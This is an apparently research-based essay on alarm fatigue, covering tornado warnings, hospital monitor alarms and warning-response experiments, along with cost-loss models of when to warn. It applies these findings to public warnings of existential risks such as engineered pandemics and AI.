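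Officials can also do harm by overestimating how much false alarms discourage people from responding. In *‘Deaf Ears’*, Mackie (2016) warns that authorities who fear tiring the public may play down a danger or delay a warning. When to accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer disasters also depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

The size of the effect probably depends most on what else people know. A family that hears a tornado warning can look at the sky, check a weather radar and remember what a tornado did to a nearby town, so the false alarm ratio is only a small part of their evidence. People in Carnation, by contrast, could not see the dam from their homes and had little information besides the siren.

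The burden of responding should matter as well. Someone who spent ten minutes in a basement because of a false alarm has little reason to ignore the next one, but someone who lost a day's wages or had a frightening drive through blocked roads may want more evidence before acting again. The studies above did not test this directly, but it could help explain why the results from Carnation differ from those of the tornado surveys.

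Most research on how the public responds to warnings concerns people who hear them occasionally. Nurses and machine operators may hear hundreds of alarms in a shift, so their responses are a poor guide to how a town will react to its third flood warning.

### Why extinction warnings are different

People in the south-eastern United States know what a tornado looks like and have often seen the damage one can do, so a run of false alarms doesn't make them doubt that tornadoes exist. Nobody has similar experience of human extinction. If the first few warnings that an engineered virus or an AI system could kill everyone seem wrong, people may conclude that the danger itself is imaginary.

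Extinction warnings also have no routine response. People can respond to a tornado warning by going to the basement for a short time, which is simple enough to do even if they doubt the warning. Responding to an extinction warning may mean supporting a treaty, accepting higher taxes or giving up a profitable technology, and most of these actions require many other people to agree. Doubts that would not stop someone from going to her basement could easily stop her from doing any of this.

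The third difference is that a correct extinction warning cannot restore trust. Suppose a forecaster with real insight is right in one in five of her warnings, and a forecaster without it is never right. Listeners who start out thinking there is a 50% chance that a forecaster has insight should lower that to about 10% after ten false alarms. One correct tornado warning would then raise it to 100%, but nobody would survive a correct extinction warning to trust her again.

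How much trust a forecaster loses after false alarms depends on how strong her claims were. If even a forecaster with insight would be right in only one warning out of 100, ten false alarms should lower the chance that she has insight from 50% to 47%. A forecaster who says "There is a 1% chance of this happening in the next ten years" risks much less credibility than one who says that it will happen, though she may also get less attention at first.

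People can keep responding even when they see no correct warnings nearby. About 30% of the respondents in Lim and colleagues' survey lived in counties where every tornado warning in five years had been false, and the survey showed no sign that higher false alarm ratios made people less likely to act. But these respondents could still see tornadoes strike other counties. The nearest equivalent for existential risk would be a smaller disaster of the same kind, such as a laboratory leak that killed thousands of people, or a correct forecast of a step on the way to catastrophe. Either could give a forecaster some credibility without proving her right about extinction.

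In Hembach-Stunden and colleagues' game, participants who had experienced disasters without a warning spent more on protection. Nobody can learn from extinction in this way, so repeated false alarms could reduce the public's willingness to act, and no experience of the real event would restore it.

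## Why does hearing many alarms weaken the response?

The average county in Lim and colleagues' tornado survey had about 13 warnings in five years, but at one hospital in San Francisco, the monitor beside an intensive-care bed averaged 187 audible alarms a day, or about one every eight minutes. Hospitals are a good place to study alarm fatigue because researchers can time responses to thousands of alarms and check which ones mattered.

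### How many hospital alarms matter

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm for 461 adults in the intensive-care units of a San Francisco hospital during March 2013. Of the 2,558,760 alarms, 381,560 made a sound and the rest appeared only on a screen. Nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms that warned of dangerous heart rhythms and found that 88.8% were false. Even a patient brushing their teeth can set off a false alarm.

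Many correct alarms needed no action either. Of 168 correct alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can kill, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment. Patients with a persistent irregular heartbeat also set off repeated alarms for a condition that had not changed.

For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 40 patients and their 36 nurses at a children's hospital in Philadelphia in 2012 and 2013. In intensive care, 76% of the alarms about a child's condition were correct, but only 13% needed action. On an ordinary ward, 39% were correct and 1% needed action. Even a perfectly accurate monitor would therefore have given intensive-care nurses many alarms that needed no action.

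In 2010 a hospital monitor gave several low-heart-rate alarms before a patient's heart stopped, and nobody working on the unit remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. According to *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, reported 98 alarm-related injuries between January 2009 and June 2012, including 80 deaths. The count doesn't show how many resulted from alarm fatigue.

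Researchers still don't agree on how to define alarm fatigue, according to Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*. Some define it as a slower or less frequent response, whatever the cause. *Associations of alarm fatigue with occupational burnout and sleep quality* reports that the American Association of Critical-Care Nurses defines it as sensory overload that makes staff less sensitive to alarms. A nurse who responds slowly because she is treating another patient has alarm fatigue under the first definition, but not necessarily under the second.

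### Do needless alarms slow nurses down?

Bonafide and colleagues measured how long nurses took to respond to potentially serious alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room. Entering the room or looking in through a door or window counted as a response. The table shows how many minutes passed before nurses had responded to half of these alarms, and to 90% of them.

| Needless alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours | Intensive care, half | Intensive care, 90% | Ward, half | Ward, 90% |
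|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 | 18.6 | 9.8 | 25.0 |
| 30–79 | 6.3 | 22.5 | 11.6 | 44.6 |
| 80 or more | 16.0 | 32.0 | 8.3 | 63.8 |

In intensive care, the median response time rose tenfold. On the ward, the median hardly changed, but the slowest responses became much slower. Chance is unlikely to explain these differences, but workload might. A child who sets off 80 alarms in two hours may differ from other patients in many ways, and the nurse may have more to do. The sample was too small to adjust for these factors.

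A larger study led by Bonafide did adjust for other influences. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that his team filmed 38 nurses caring for 100 children in 2014 and 2015. Only 50 of 11,745 alarms, about one in 235, needed action. The table gives the adjusted median response times.

| Faster response | Minutes | Slower response | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
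| Alarm for a life-threatening heart rhythm | 1.2 | Any other alarm | 10.4 |
| Nurse had one patient | 3.5 | Nurse had more than two | 10.6 |
| Nurse had under a year's experience | 4.4 | Nurse had a year or more | 8.8 |
| An earlier alarm had needed action | 5.5 | None had | 10.7 |
| No family in the room | 6.3 | Family in the room | 11.7 |

The number of needless alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to how quickly nurses responded. This is the better of the two tests, so the evidence that a recent run of needless alarms slows nurses down is weak. Fatigue could still build up over months, which a two-hour count would miss. Experienced nurses responded more slowly, which fits that explanation, but experience may also teach nurses which alarms can wait.

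A slow response can be good judgement. Nurses reached children with a suspected life-threatening rhythm in about a minute, and they may have taken longer when a parent was there because someone was already watching the child. In another study, nine nurses chose not to respond to 67% of alarms. Becker's Hospital Review's *nurses failed to respond to nearly 70 of alarms in pediatric unit* reports that they most often did so because something about the situation reassured them, such as a medical team already in the room. Many alarms also stop by themselves. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* found that 87% of 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit lasted 30 seconds or less.

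Staff also seem to keep responding quickly to the most serious alarms when they are busy. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, studied 396,011 alarms at three Swedish hospitals. Staff typically confirmed a high-severity alarm in 11 seconds and a low-severity one in 132. For every 100 extra alarms an hour, they took about 0.8 seconds longer to confirm a high-severity alarm and about 21 seconds longer to confirm a low-severity one.

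### Four ways a response can weaken

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, which call for different remedies.

| Mechanism | What happens | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | People stop noticing a repeated signal, even if it is always right | Fewer or more varied signals |
| Learned distrust | People come to believe that alarms are usually wrong | More accurate alarms |
| Overload | People notice the alarm but are busy with something else | More staff or fewer tasks |
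| Matching | People answer roughly the share of alarms they expect to be valid | A way to tell which alarms are valid |

The hospital evidence for habituation is mostly indirect. The staff who could not remember the alarms in 2010 may have stopped noticing them, or they may have heard them, dismissed them and forgotten.

Laboratory evidence that people learn to distrust alarms is better. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) describes a 1995 experiment by Getty and colleagues. Participants usually responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were valid, but much more slowly when only 25% were. In Philadelphia, nurses responded twice as fast when an earlier alarm had needed action. This might be because a real emergency restores trust, but these children were probably also sicker, which gave nurses good reason to hurry whether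 or not they trusted the monitor.

The clearest evidence for overload comes from hospitals, where nurses with more than two patients took three times as long to respond to alarms as those with one. The busier nurses may have trusted the alarms just as much but been unable to leave another child.

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton found evidence of matching in a 1995 experiment, which Manzey and colleagues also describe. They gave participants alarms that were valid 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Most participants answered a larger share of the alarms when a larger share were valid, and only about 10% of participants answered all or none.

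Matching the response rate to the share of valid alarms is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell valid alarms from false ones. If 30% of alarms are valid and she answers 30% of them at random, she will make the right choice 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58% of the time, compared with 70% if she ignores them all. If missing a real emergency is much worse than responding needlessly, she should answer every alarm.

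### What happens when people can check an alarm

Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with 256 students, who played a chemical plant operator. Containers passed a control station about six times a minute, and a red light warned of a faulty one. Students had five seconds to send the container for rework or let it pass, while also doing arithmetic to order chemicals. They gained two points for each right decision about a container and lost two for each wrong decision, and their pay depended on their points.

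The researchers divided the students into groups whose alarms were valid 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. Every group used the same detector, which caught 80% of faulty containers and gave a false alarm for 40% of good ones. The share of valid alarms therefore depended on how many containers were faulty. If 5% were faulty, about 10% of alarms were valid, and if 82% were faulty, about 90% of alarms were valid. All students practised with the system and then saw its true error rates.

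In the first experiment, students could not check an alarm. Of the 35 students whose alarms were valid half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms, 16 answered some and three answered nearly all. When 70% or 90% of alarms were valid, 16 of 21 students answered nearly all of them. In the other three experiments, students could look at the container's readings before deciding whether to answer. The table shows what students did when only 10% of alarms were valid.

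| Experiment | Students in total | Could they check an alarm? | Other tasks | Response when 10% were valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | No | One | Answered about 16% and ignored the rest |
| 2 | 80 | Yes, in about 8 seconds | One | Checked almost all |
| 3 | 60 | Yes, in about 14 seconds | One | Checked most |
| 4 | 60 | Yes | Two | Ignored most |

Being able to check each alarm stopped students from ignoring them. Knowing how often the alarms were valid was not enough, since students knew this in all four experiments. In the second experiment, no student whose alarms were mostly false ignored 90% or more of them. Students whose alarms were valid 10% of the time made the right decision on 98% of alarms, compared with 87% for those whose alarms were valid 90% of the time, because the second group often obeyed without checking.

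Checking alarms reduced the number of orders students completed. Those whose alarms were valid half the time or less completed about 19% fewer orders than similar students in the first experiment. When the researchers added another task in the fourth experiment, students again ignored most alarms when only 10% were valid, but still checked most when 30% were valid.

Students were also willing to act on an alarm with a 10% chance of being false, but seldom willing to ignore one with a 10% chance of being true. Both kinds of mistake had the same effect on their score, so they seem to have thought missing a fault was worse than responding needlessly.

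These results come from comparing separate experiments, and the researchers did not randomly decide which students could check. The sessions were also too short to show what happens after months of alarms. But the difference between the first two experiments is large, and it fits the hospital evidence that people respond according to what else they know and what else they have to do.

### Trusting the alarm and trusting silence

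Alarm researchers distinguish two kinds of dependence on a warning system. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, as a nurse does when she goes to the bedside because a monitor is beeping. Reliance means carrying on with other work while the alarm is silent, trusting it to warn of any danger, as the nurse does when she attends to another patient.

False alarms should mainly reduce compliance (responding when an alarm sounds), while missed alarms should reduce reliance (trusting that silence means no danger). In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe tested this with student pilots who did a steering task while watching for other aircraft. When the alert gave more false alarms and fewer misses, pilots complied with it less but steered better. Wickens and Colcombe had predicted better steering because pilots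 who expect few misses don't have to keep watching the traffic display. They concluded that a higher rate of false alarms can be worth accepting.

Other researchers have found that false alarms can reduce reliance too. In Wiczorek and Meyer's *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, 72 students looked at a blurry grid of digits for one second and decided whether it contained a 3. An automatic cue advised them, and they could accept a small penalty to look again. Some students thought they were screening for cancer, others that they were sorting tissue into two types. When the cue gave many false alarms, the cancer group often looked again, even when the cue had found nothing. The tissue-sorting group looked again much less.

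This suggests that false alarms may also make people doubt an alarm's silence when the stakes seem high, but the evidence is weak. The cancer group also often looked again when a cue with equal error rates found nothing, so they may simply have been afraid of missing a cancer. Manzey and colleagues found no clear sign that false alarms reduced reliance, although they had not designed their experiments to test this.

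Misses can quickly reduce reliance. In the second chemical-plant experiment, students whose green lights were right 98% of the time almost never checked them. When the lights were right 93% of the time, students checked about 40% of them.

### Alarms that show how likely the danger is

A graded alarm uses several levels to show how likely the danger is, instead of only signalling yes or no. *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk) compared three alarm systems in the same simulated plant, with 44 students who could not check the alarms. Each system gave 68 alarms per 100 containers, and about 29 of those alarms were valid.

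| System | Colour | Alarms | Share valid | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Two alarm levels | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Three alarm levels | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

Students with graded alarms did not respond significantly less often overall, but they were better at choosing which alarms to answer. They made fewer wrong decisions with two levels than with a yes-or-no alarm, and fewer still with three. The improvement came from fewer needless actions, as they did not miss significantly fewer faults. With three levels, students treated yellow almost like an all-clear, although about six of the 34 yellow alarms were valid. Wiczorek and colleagues point out that a yes-or-no alarm with a stricter threshold might have worked just as well.

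Results from other experiments are mixed. *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) found that graded alarms increased trust, compliance and performance, and worked best when people could also check them. But Wickens and Colcombe's pilots did no better overall with a "maybe" level than without one. The pilots could see the other aircraft, so they may have learned little from the extra level.

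### What carries over to warnings of existential risk

Evidence from nurses and students applies to public warnings of existential risk only by analogy. A nurse hears hundreds of alarms and knows how to respond to each. She checks the patient, treats any problem, and the alarm stops. Extinction warnings have no such routine response, so someone who ignores one may be tired of warnings or may see nothing useful to do.

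Habituation to a sound is probably the weakest part of the analogy, because public warnings are less frequent and more varied than hospital alarms. Overload is more relevant, since most people who hear a warning about existential risk also have jobs, families and other causes to think about, much as a nurse has other patients. Hospitals can respond faster by giving each nurse fewer patients. Governments could similarly have a small agency assess warnings, so that the response doesn't depend on busy people noticing each one.

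The experiments on checking also suggest a use for such an agency. Like the students in the first chemical-plant experiment, most citizens can't tell whether a warning about AI or a pathogen is valid. People who issue warnings could help by publishing evidence that independent experts can examine. The benefit would probably be smaller than in the experiments, because students who could check an alarm needed only seconds, whereas experts may study an existential risk for years and still disagree.

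Graded warnings could be dangerous if people treated the lowest level as an all-clear. Students ignored 33 of 34 yellow alarms, which were valid 18% of the time. This was sensible because they lost only two points for missing a fault, but an 18% chance of extinction would justify an enormous response. A public scale for existential risk should therefore state both how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be.

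### When the warnings are true

People may also tire of warnings that are always right. If the risk of nuclear war stayed at 1% a year, experts could truthfully issue the same warning every January, but people would learn nothing new from it after the first year. Hospitals have an equivalent problem, and Drew and colleagues suggest sounding the alarm for atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heartbeat, only when it starts or stops. Similarly, experts could save their most prominent warnings for when the risk changes or there is something new to do about it, and publish the unchanged estimate where people can find it.

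In Lim and colleagues' survey, the number of tornado warnings didn't predict whether people said they had acted. But those warnings were too rare, and too often false, to show how people would respond to accurate weekly warnings.

Some psychologists suggest that people have a "finite pool of worry", so worrying more about one danger makes them worry less about others. This differs from alarm fatigue because even a single warning about a new danger could reduce concern about an old one. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, reading headlines about existential risk from AI didn't consistently make people less concerned about its present harms, which counts somewhat against this idea. But both dangers came from the same technology, so worry about AI could still displace worry about nuclear war or climate change.

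Even if people can worry about any number of dangers, they have limited time and money, so a campaign can make them more worried about one danger without making them do more about it.

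## When should a warning be given if false alarms cost trust?

Anyone who issues warnings has to choose a threshold for how likely a danger must be before they warn of it. Lowering it causes more false alarms but fewer missed dangers. Meteorologists often choose the threshold with the cost-loss rule, which compares the cost of protective action with the loss it would prevent.

### The cost-loss rule

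Let *C* be the cost of acting, *L* the loss if the danger comes and nobody acts, and *p* the probability that it comes. Doing nothing has an expected loss of *pL*. Acting costs *C* whether or not the danger comes. People should therefore act when *C* is less than *pL*, that is, when *p* is greater than *C/L*.

Roulston and Smith (2004) apply this to Aesop's fable in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. If six villagers each spend an hour chasing a wolf and their time is worth $10 an hour, responding costs $60. If the wolf would otherwise kill three sheep worth $200 each, the loss is $600. The cost-loss ratio is 10%, so the boy should shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%.

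This rule can produce many false alarms. If the chance of a wolf were exactly 10% every time the boy shouted, 90 of every 100 shouts would be false. The villagers would spend $6,000 responding to those 100 shouts and save $6,000 worth of sheep, so they would break even. In the fable, they stopped responding after two or three false alarms.

The calculation assumes that acting prevents the whole loss. If the villagers could save only half the sheep, they should respond only when the chance of a wolf is above 20%.

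The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse found the same logic in the body's defences. In *What's Your Law?* (2004), he proposes that an ideal body would vomit or panic whenever doing so would cause less harm than it could expect otherwise. He calls this the smoke detector principle, because people put up with a detector that goes off when they burn the toast. In *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry*, he recalls that he could not at first believe his own calculations, which showed that when a defence does little harm, false alarms should vastly outnumber responses to real danger.

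The boy who cried wolf needs the villagers to cooperate, whereas a body can trigger its own defences. People who are tired of false alarms can ignore a warning or even turn it off. *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee, 2026) gives the example of the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, where a blowout killed 11 workers in 2010. The crew had switched off the general alarm so that false alarms would not wake people at 3 a.m., and this may have added to the deaths.

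### If false alarms reduce compliance

Roulston and Smith therefore let compliance depend on the threshold. Let *w* be the probability above which the boy shouts, *q* the share of villagers who respond and *c* the cost-loss ratio. They first assume that every probability of a wolf between 0 and 100% is equally common. The average cost, as a fraction of *L*, is then

1/2 + qc(1 − w) − q(1 − w²)/2

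The first term is the average loss if nobody ever responds, the second is the cost of responding, and the third is the loss that responding prevents. If *q* is the same at every threshold, the total is lowest when *w* = *c*, which is the ordinary cost-loss rule.

But if people respond less when warnings are less certain, the boy may do better with a higher threshold. Roulston and Smith try the simplest assumption, *q* = *w*, so that 30% of villagers respond if he shouts at 30% and 80% respond if he shouts at 80%. Putting *w* in place of *q* and setting the slope of the cost to zero gives

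3w² − 4cw + 2c − 1 = 0

The solution with the lowest cost is

w = 2c/3 + √(4c² − 6c + 3)/3

This is about 58% when *c* is close to zero and 59% when *c* is 10%. The table applies the model to the wolf.

| The boy shouts above | Villagers who respond | Shouts that are false | Wolves that come without a shout | Average cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never shouts | None | None | 100% | $300 |
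| 10% | 100% | 45% | 1% | $57 |
| 10% | 10% | 45% | 1% | $276 |
| 59% | 59% | 21% | 34% | $199 |

If everyone always responded, the boy should shout when the chance of a wolf reaches 10%. With the assumed loss of trust from false alarms, waiting until the chance reaches 59% saves the village $77 a day, even though a third of wolves then come without warning.

The 59% comes from a severe assumption about compliance, not from data. It implies that with a threshold of 10%, only one villager in ten responds even though over half of the boy's shouts are correct. Researchers have measured much smaller cry-wolf effects for weather warnings.

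Roulston and Smith also tried a more flexible version, in which *q* equals *w* raised to the power λ. A higher λ means less tolerance of false alarms. The next table gives the best threshold for several values of λ, again with a cost-loss ratio of 10% and evenly spread probabilities.

| λ | Share who respond if the threshold is 10% | Best threshold | Share who respond at the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
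| 0 | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 79% | 25% | 87% |
| 0.2 | 63% | 33% | 80% |
| 1 | 10% | 59% | 59% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 78% | 47% |

The best threshold therefore depends heavily on how tolerant people are, and Roulston and Smith acknowledge that nobody knows much about this.

Adjusting the warning threshold helps little when confident forecasts are rare, as they usually are for severe weather. If people respond only to near-certain warnings and forecasters are rarely nearly certain, few people will respond whatever the threshold. Roulston and Smith found that the adjustment then cuts the average cost by less than 5%. It helps most when confident forecasts are common, action costs little and people are only slightly intolerant of false alarms. With a cost-loss ratio of 1% and a λ of about 0.2, raising the threshold from 1% to about 30% cuts the cost by more than half.

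The UK Met Office used a 60% threshold for its early warnings of severe weather, close to the 58% in the simple model. But Roulston and Smith calculate that, because severe weather is rare, this threshold would make sense only if the public were very intolerant of false alarms, with λ possibly above 3.

For existential risks, warning only when the probability is near 60% would usually mean never warning. Few forecasters put the chance of extinction in the next decade near that high, and by the time they did, it might be too late to act.

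The model also leaves out any loss of trust from failing to warn. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* contrasts the 1976–77 evacuation around La Soufrière, a Caribbean volcano, with failures to warn of eruptions at Ontake in Japan and Whakaari in New Zealand. The feared eruption at La Soufrière did not come, but people later judged the evacuation justified. The failures to warn drew lasting criticism. These are a few selected cases, but they suggest that an agency that is cautious about issuing warnings can lose trust too.

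### Publishing the probability

Roulston and Smith propose that forecasters publish the probability and let users decide what to do. A forecaster who says only "Wolf!" has to guess the villagers' cost-loss ratio and their tolerance of false alarms. If she says "There is a 15% chance of a wolf", a villager whose threshold for responding is 10% can act, while one who would respond only if the chance were at least 20% can stay at home.

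Publishing the probability also removes a reason to distort the forecast. *Warning Against Recurring Risks* models a public agency, such as the World Health Organization, that has private information about a series of threats and wants people to respond to future warnings as well as the current one. In the model, an agency with a poor reputation understates threats, while one with a good reputation sometimes exaggerates them. Only an agency with a moderate reputation reports everything it knows. This is a mathematical result, not a finding about real agencies, but it shows how trying to protect its credibility can lead an agency to mislead people.

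Forecasters may also let the stakes influence the probabilities they report. *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications* examines this among weather forecasters in Southeast Asia. The researchers predicted that forecasters would use a higher likelihood category for a severe impact than for an equally likely minor one, because understating a severe danger is so harmful. If forecasters do this and users then apply the cost-loss rule, severity affects the decision twice.

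In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, Bolton and Katok (2018) tested whether people make better decisions with a probability or with plain advice. In each of 100 rounds, 240 American students could pay for protection or risk losing 100 tokens. The chance of a loss changed every round and averaged 50%. Some students saw only the probability, some only advice on what to do, some both and some neither. The table shows how often they made the choice that the forecast favoured.

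| Cost of protection | Choice the forecast favoured | Probability only | Advice only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 tokens | Pay for protection | 88% | 62% | 82% |
| 75 tokens | Take the risk | 81% | 86% | 83% |
| 25 tokens | Pay for protection | 78% | 87% | 83% |
| 25 tokens | Take the risk | 94% | 68% | 91% |

Without a forecast, most students paid for protection when it cost 25 tokens and took the risk when it cost 75. Probabilities worked better than advice when the forecast favoured changing this usual choice, and advice worked better when it didn't. False alarms made students less willing to change their usual choice in every group that received forecasts, but the effect was largest among those who saw only advice. In a second experiment, explaining how the advice was calculated did little to make up for leaving out the probability.

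People who warn of existential risk usually ask others to do something they would not otherwise do. The first row is the closest match to that situation, and it supports giving a probability. But the students faced a large chance of loss in most rounds, and the probabilities they saw were always accurate. Nobody has shown that people respond as well to a 2% chance of a disaster they have never experienced, especially when experts disagree about the 2%.

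Leaving the decision to users also assumes that they can weigh false alarms against missed alarms. Ugarov and colleagues asked 207 people how much they would pay for warning signals with different error rates. Participants faced a 5% to 30% chance of losing $20 and could pay $5 to protect themselves. They paid too much for poor signals and too little for good ones, and most likely did not distinguish between the two kinds of error. When the danger was unlikely, they gave too little weight to the cost of false alarms. Roulston and Smith assumed the opposite, that people are intolerant of false alarms, but these participants valued the signals in advance and had not yet experienced a run of false alarms.

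### The boy who cried 5%

In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the boy shouts "there's a 5% chance there's a wolf!" on three days. Everyone comes the first time, some come the second, and nobody comes the third, when a wolf eats the whole village. The post concludes that people should expect many false alarms before a catastrophe and should not treat them as strong evidence that the danger is unreal.

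The boy is right to shout, by this arithmetic, but only because the stakes are so high. In Roulston and Smith's village, a 5% chance of losing $600 worth of sheep is an expected loss of $30, so the villagers should not spend $60 on responding. In the parable, they could lose their lives. Suppose they initially think it equally likely that a wolf comes after 5% of the boy's shouts and that none ever does. Two false alarms reduce the probability that he is a useful lookout only to about 47%. His third shout therefore still means a 2.4% chance that everyone will die, and it is well worth an hour's work to guard against that.

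One commenter on the post distinguishes two things the boy might mean. He might be saying every day that there is a 5% chance of a wolf that evening, in which case the villagers are wrong to panic. Or he might be sounding an alarm whenever he thinks there is at least a 5% chance that a wolf is already in the village, in which case they might come to ignore him as people ignore an oversensitive car alarm. A steady risk calls for permanent protection, such as a fence, while a new sign of danger calls for an immediate response.

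The villagers also cannot easily check the 5% figure. Even if it is accurate, there is a 36% chance that 20 shouts in a row will be false, so for weeks they could hardly tell an accurate boy from one who exaggerates a chance of one in 10,000. The blog post *how much should the ideal person cry wolf* argues that if a disaster would be a hundred times as bad as responding, up to 99 false alarms can be worthwhile, but that alarmists should not be able to excuse any number of failures by saying they gave only a low probability. It proposes collecting people's predictions and scoring them.

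Rare warnings take too long to score, but the boy could build a record sooner by also forecasting more common events that his reasoning implies, such as fresh tracks near the village or a missing sheep.

### The cost to the person who warns

A false alarm can burden the people who respond and reduce their trust in later warnings. It can also damage the reputation of the person who gave the warning. In *Crying wolf*, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) ran ten studies with 5,342 participants and found that people are reluctant to warn about unlikely but large risks because they fear blame if nothing happens.

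In the first study, 397 Americans imagined being experts who saw a 5% chance that a dangerous new virus would emerge within three years. They could recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine that would prevent all the harm, including millions of deaths. On a scale from 1 to 7, their willingness to warn averaged 5.25 if they could warn anonymously and 4.56 if their names would be public. Even if the virus killed only two million people, the vaccine would save an expected 100,000 lives at $100,000 each, so the recommendation was easy to justify.

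Another study compared a 1% chance of a storm killing 100 million people with a 99% chance of one killing a million. The expected deaths are almost equal, but the 539 participants were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income to stay anonymous when warning of the unlikely storm (3.67 compared with 3.24). In a similar study, 500 AI researchers expected more criticism for warning about an unlikely but severe AI risk than about a likely but smaller one.

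The fear of being blamed for a false alarm has some basis. Participants, including judges and lawyers, considered a warning less justified when the danger did not occur, even though the warner could not have known it wouldn't. They blamed warners less for a false alarm if the warners had stated how unlikely the danger was. People were more willing to warn when others had already done so or when there was objective evidence of the danger.

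These studies measured hypothetical decisions, and most differences were well under one point on the scale. Average willingness to warn in public about the virus was still above the midpoint. Real experts might be more willing to warn, or less willing because their careers are at stake.

Even a small fear of blame can lead an expert to set her threshold for warning much too high for society. Suppose she would lose as much reputation from a false alarm as she would gain from a correct warning, and would lose nothing by staying silent. If she cared only about her reputation, she would warn only when the danger was more likely than not, so she would not warn about the storm with a 1% chance of killing 100 million people.

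Price (2022) argues in *Risk and Scientific Reputation* that scientists who warn of novel risks from new technology have little data and must speculate, so they may face disapproval for holding unconventional views as well as for being doomsayers. *Big bang, low bar* adds that people whose interests a warning threatens have a reason to discredit whoever gives it. It recommends designing institutions to guard against this, for example by denying hospital managers the power to overrule consultants on critical care.

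Caviola and colleagues suggest systems that let experts warn anonymously. Anonymity protects the expert, but it makes it harder for the public to judge her past forecasts or see who pays her. A trusted body could confirm her expertise, check for conflicts of interest and score all her forecasts under one pseudonym. Asking every expert in a field for regular estimates would also help, because reporting a 2% risk would then be routine.

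### Why existential risks don't fit the wolf model

Roulston and Smith's model minimises the average cost over many days, in which the village survives every wolf. Extinction can happen only once, so it can't be averaged this way, and trust that experts save for a later warning is useless if the first danger kills everyone.

A simple example shows when withholding a warning to preserve trust could make sense. Suppose experts see a 2% chance of extinction from a current danger and a 10% chance from a different, later one. Each warning has a 50% chance of making governments act, and action removes the danger. Warning now cuts the risk by 1 percentage point. If a false alarm lowered the chance of action on the second danger from 50% to 46%, it would add about 0.4 points to the later risk, so the experts should warn now. They should stay silent only if one false alarm would lower the chance of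 later action below about 40%. These figures leave out the cost of acting, which people are likely to dispute.

The villagers know what an hour of their time is worth, but people disagree about how much a treaty restricting a profitable technology would cost and how well it would work. At $5 million a life, the deaths of all 8.2 billion people now alive would be a loss of $41 quadrillion. A $1 trillion programme that was certain to prevent extinction would be worthwhile if the probability of extinction were above one in 41,000. If the programme removed only 1% of the danger, the probability would have to be above one in 410. People can therefore disagree about whether to warn because they disagree about whether the proposed action would work.

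People can also have different thresholds because they have different amounts to lose. A commenter on *how much should the ideal person cry wolf* imagines a shepherd who loses a hundredth as much by giving a warning as a wolf would destroy, while his neighbours lose a tenth as much by responding. A twentieth false alarm might be worthwhile for the shepherd but not for them, and after it they might ignore him even if a wolf came. Similarly, a researcher who loses little by calling for a ban should not assume that everyone else would lose little from the ban.

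People who give warnings also share a reputation. If 20 experts each warn of a different danger with a 5% chance, about 19 of the dangers will probably not occur, even if every estimate is right. The public may remember only that "experts" were wrong 19 times. The same blog post reports that people have asked its author whether AI safety researchers "cried wolf" about an earlier GPT model. It also suggests that fear of damaging the whole movement's credibility keeps others quiet.

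Warnings can also become too frequent when speakers share a reputation, because a campaigner who exaggerates gets all the attention but bears only part of the lost trust. Fear of personal blame discourages warnings, so the loudest ones may come from people who worry least about being wrong. The public could reduce both problems by judging each speaker on her own forecasts. That is difficult when, as a commenter on the parable points out, many speakers give estimates of existential risk that range from negligible to almost certain.

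### Alert levels with agreed responses

The wolf model offers only two choices, to respond or to stay at home, but governments can respond by degrees. They might monitor a danger when it is unlikely, make preparations if it grows and impose emergency measures only when it is close. These measures differ in cost and in how much of the loss they prevent, so each has its own threshold.

Another commenter on the parable suggests that governments treat biological threats as they treat terrorism, by monitoring them continuously and setting alert levels, with responses agreed in advance for each level. The following invented plan shows how the cost-loss rule could set the levels for a pandemic that would cause $10 trillion of damage.

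| Level | Agreed response | Cost | Loss it would prevent | Start when the chance within a year exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test waste water and share samples between laboratories | $1 billion | $500 billion | 0.2% |
| 2 | Stockpile masks and develop trial vaccines | $20 billion | $2 trillion | 1% |
| 3 | Begin mass production of vaccines | $100 billion | $2 trillion | 5% |
| 4 | Close schools and restrict travel | $1.5 trillion | $3 trillion | 50% |

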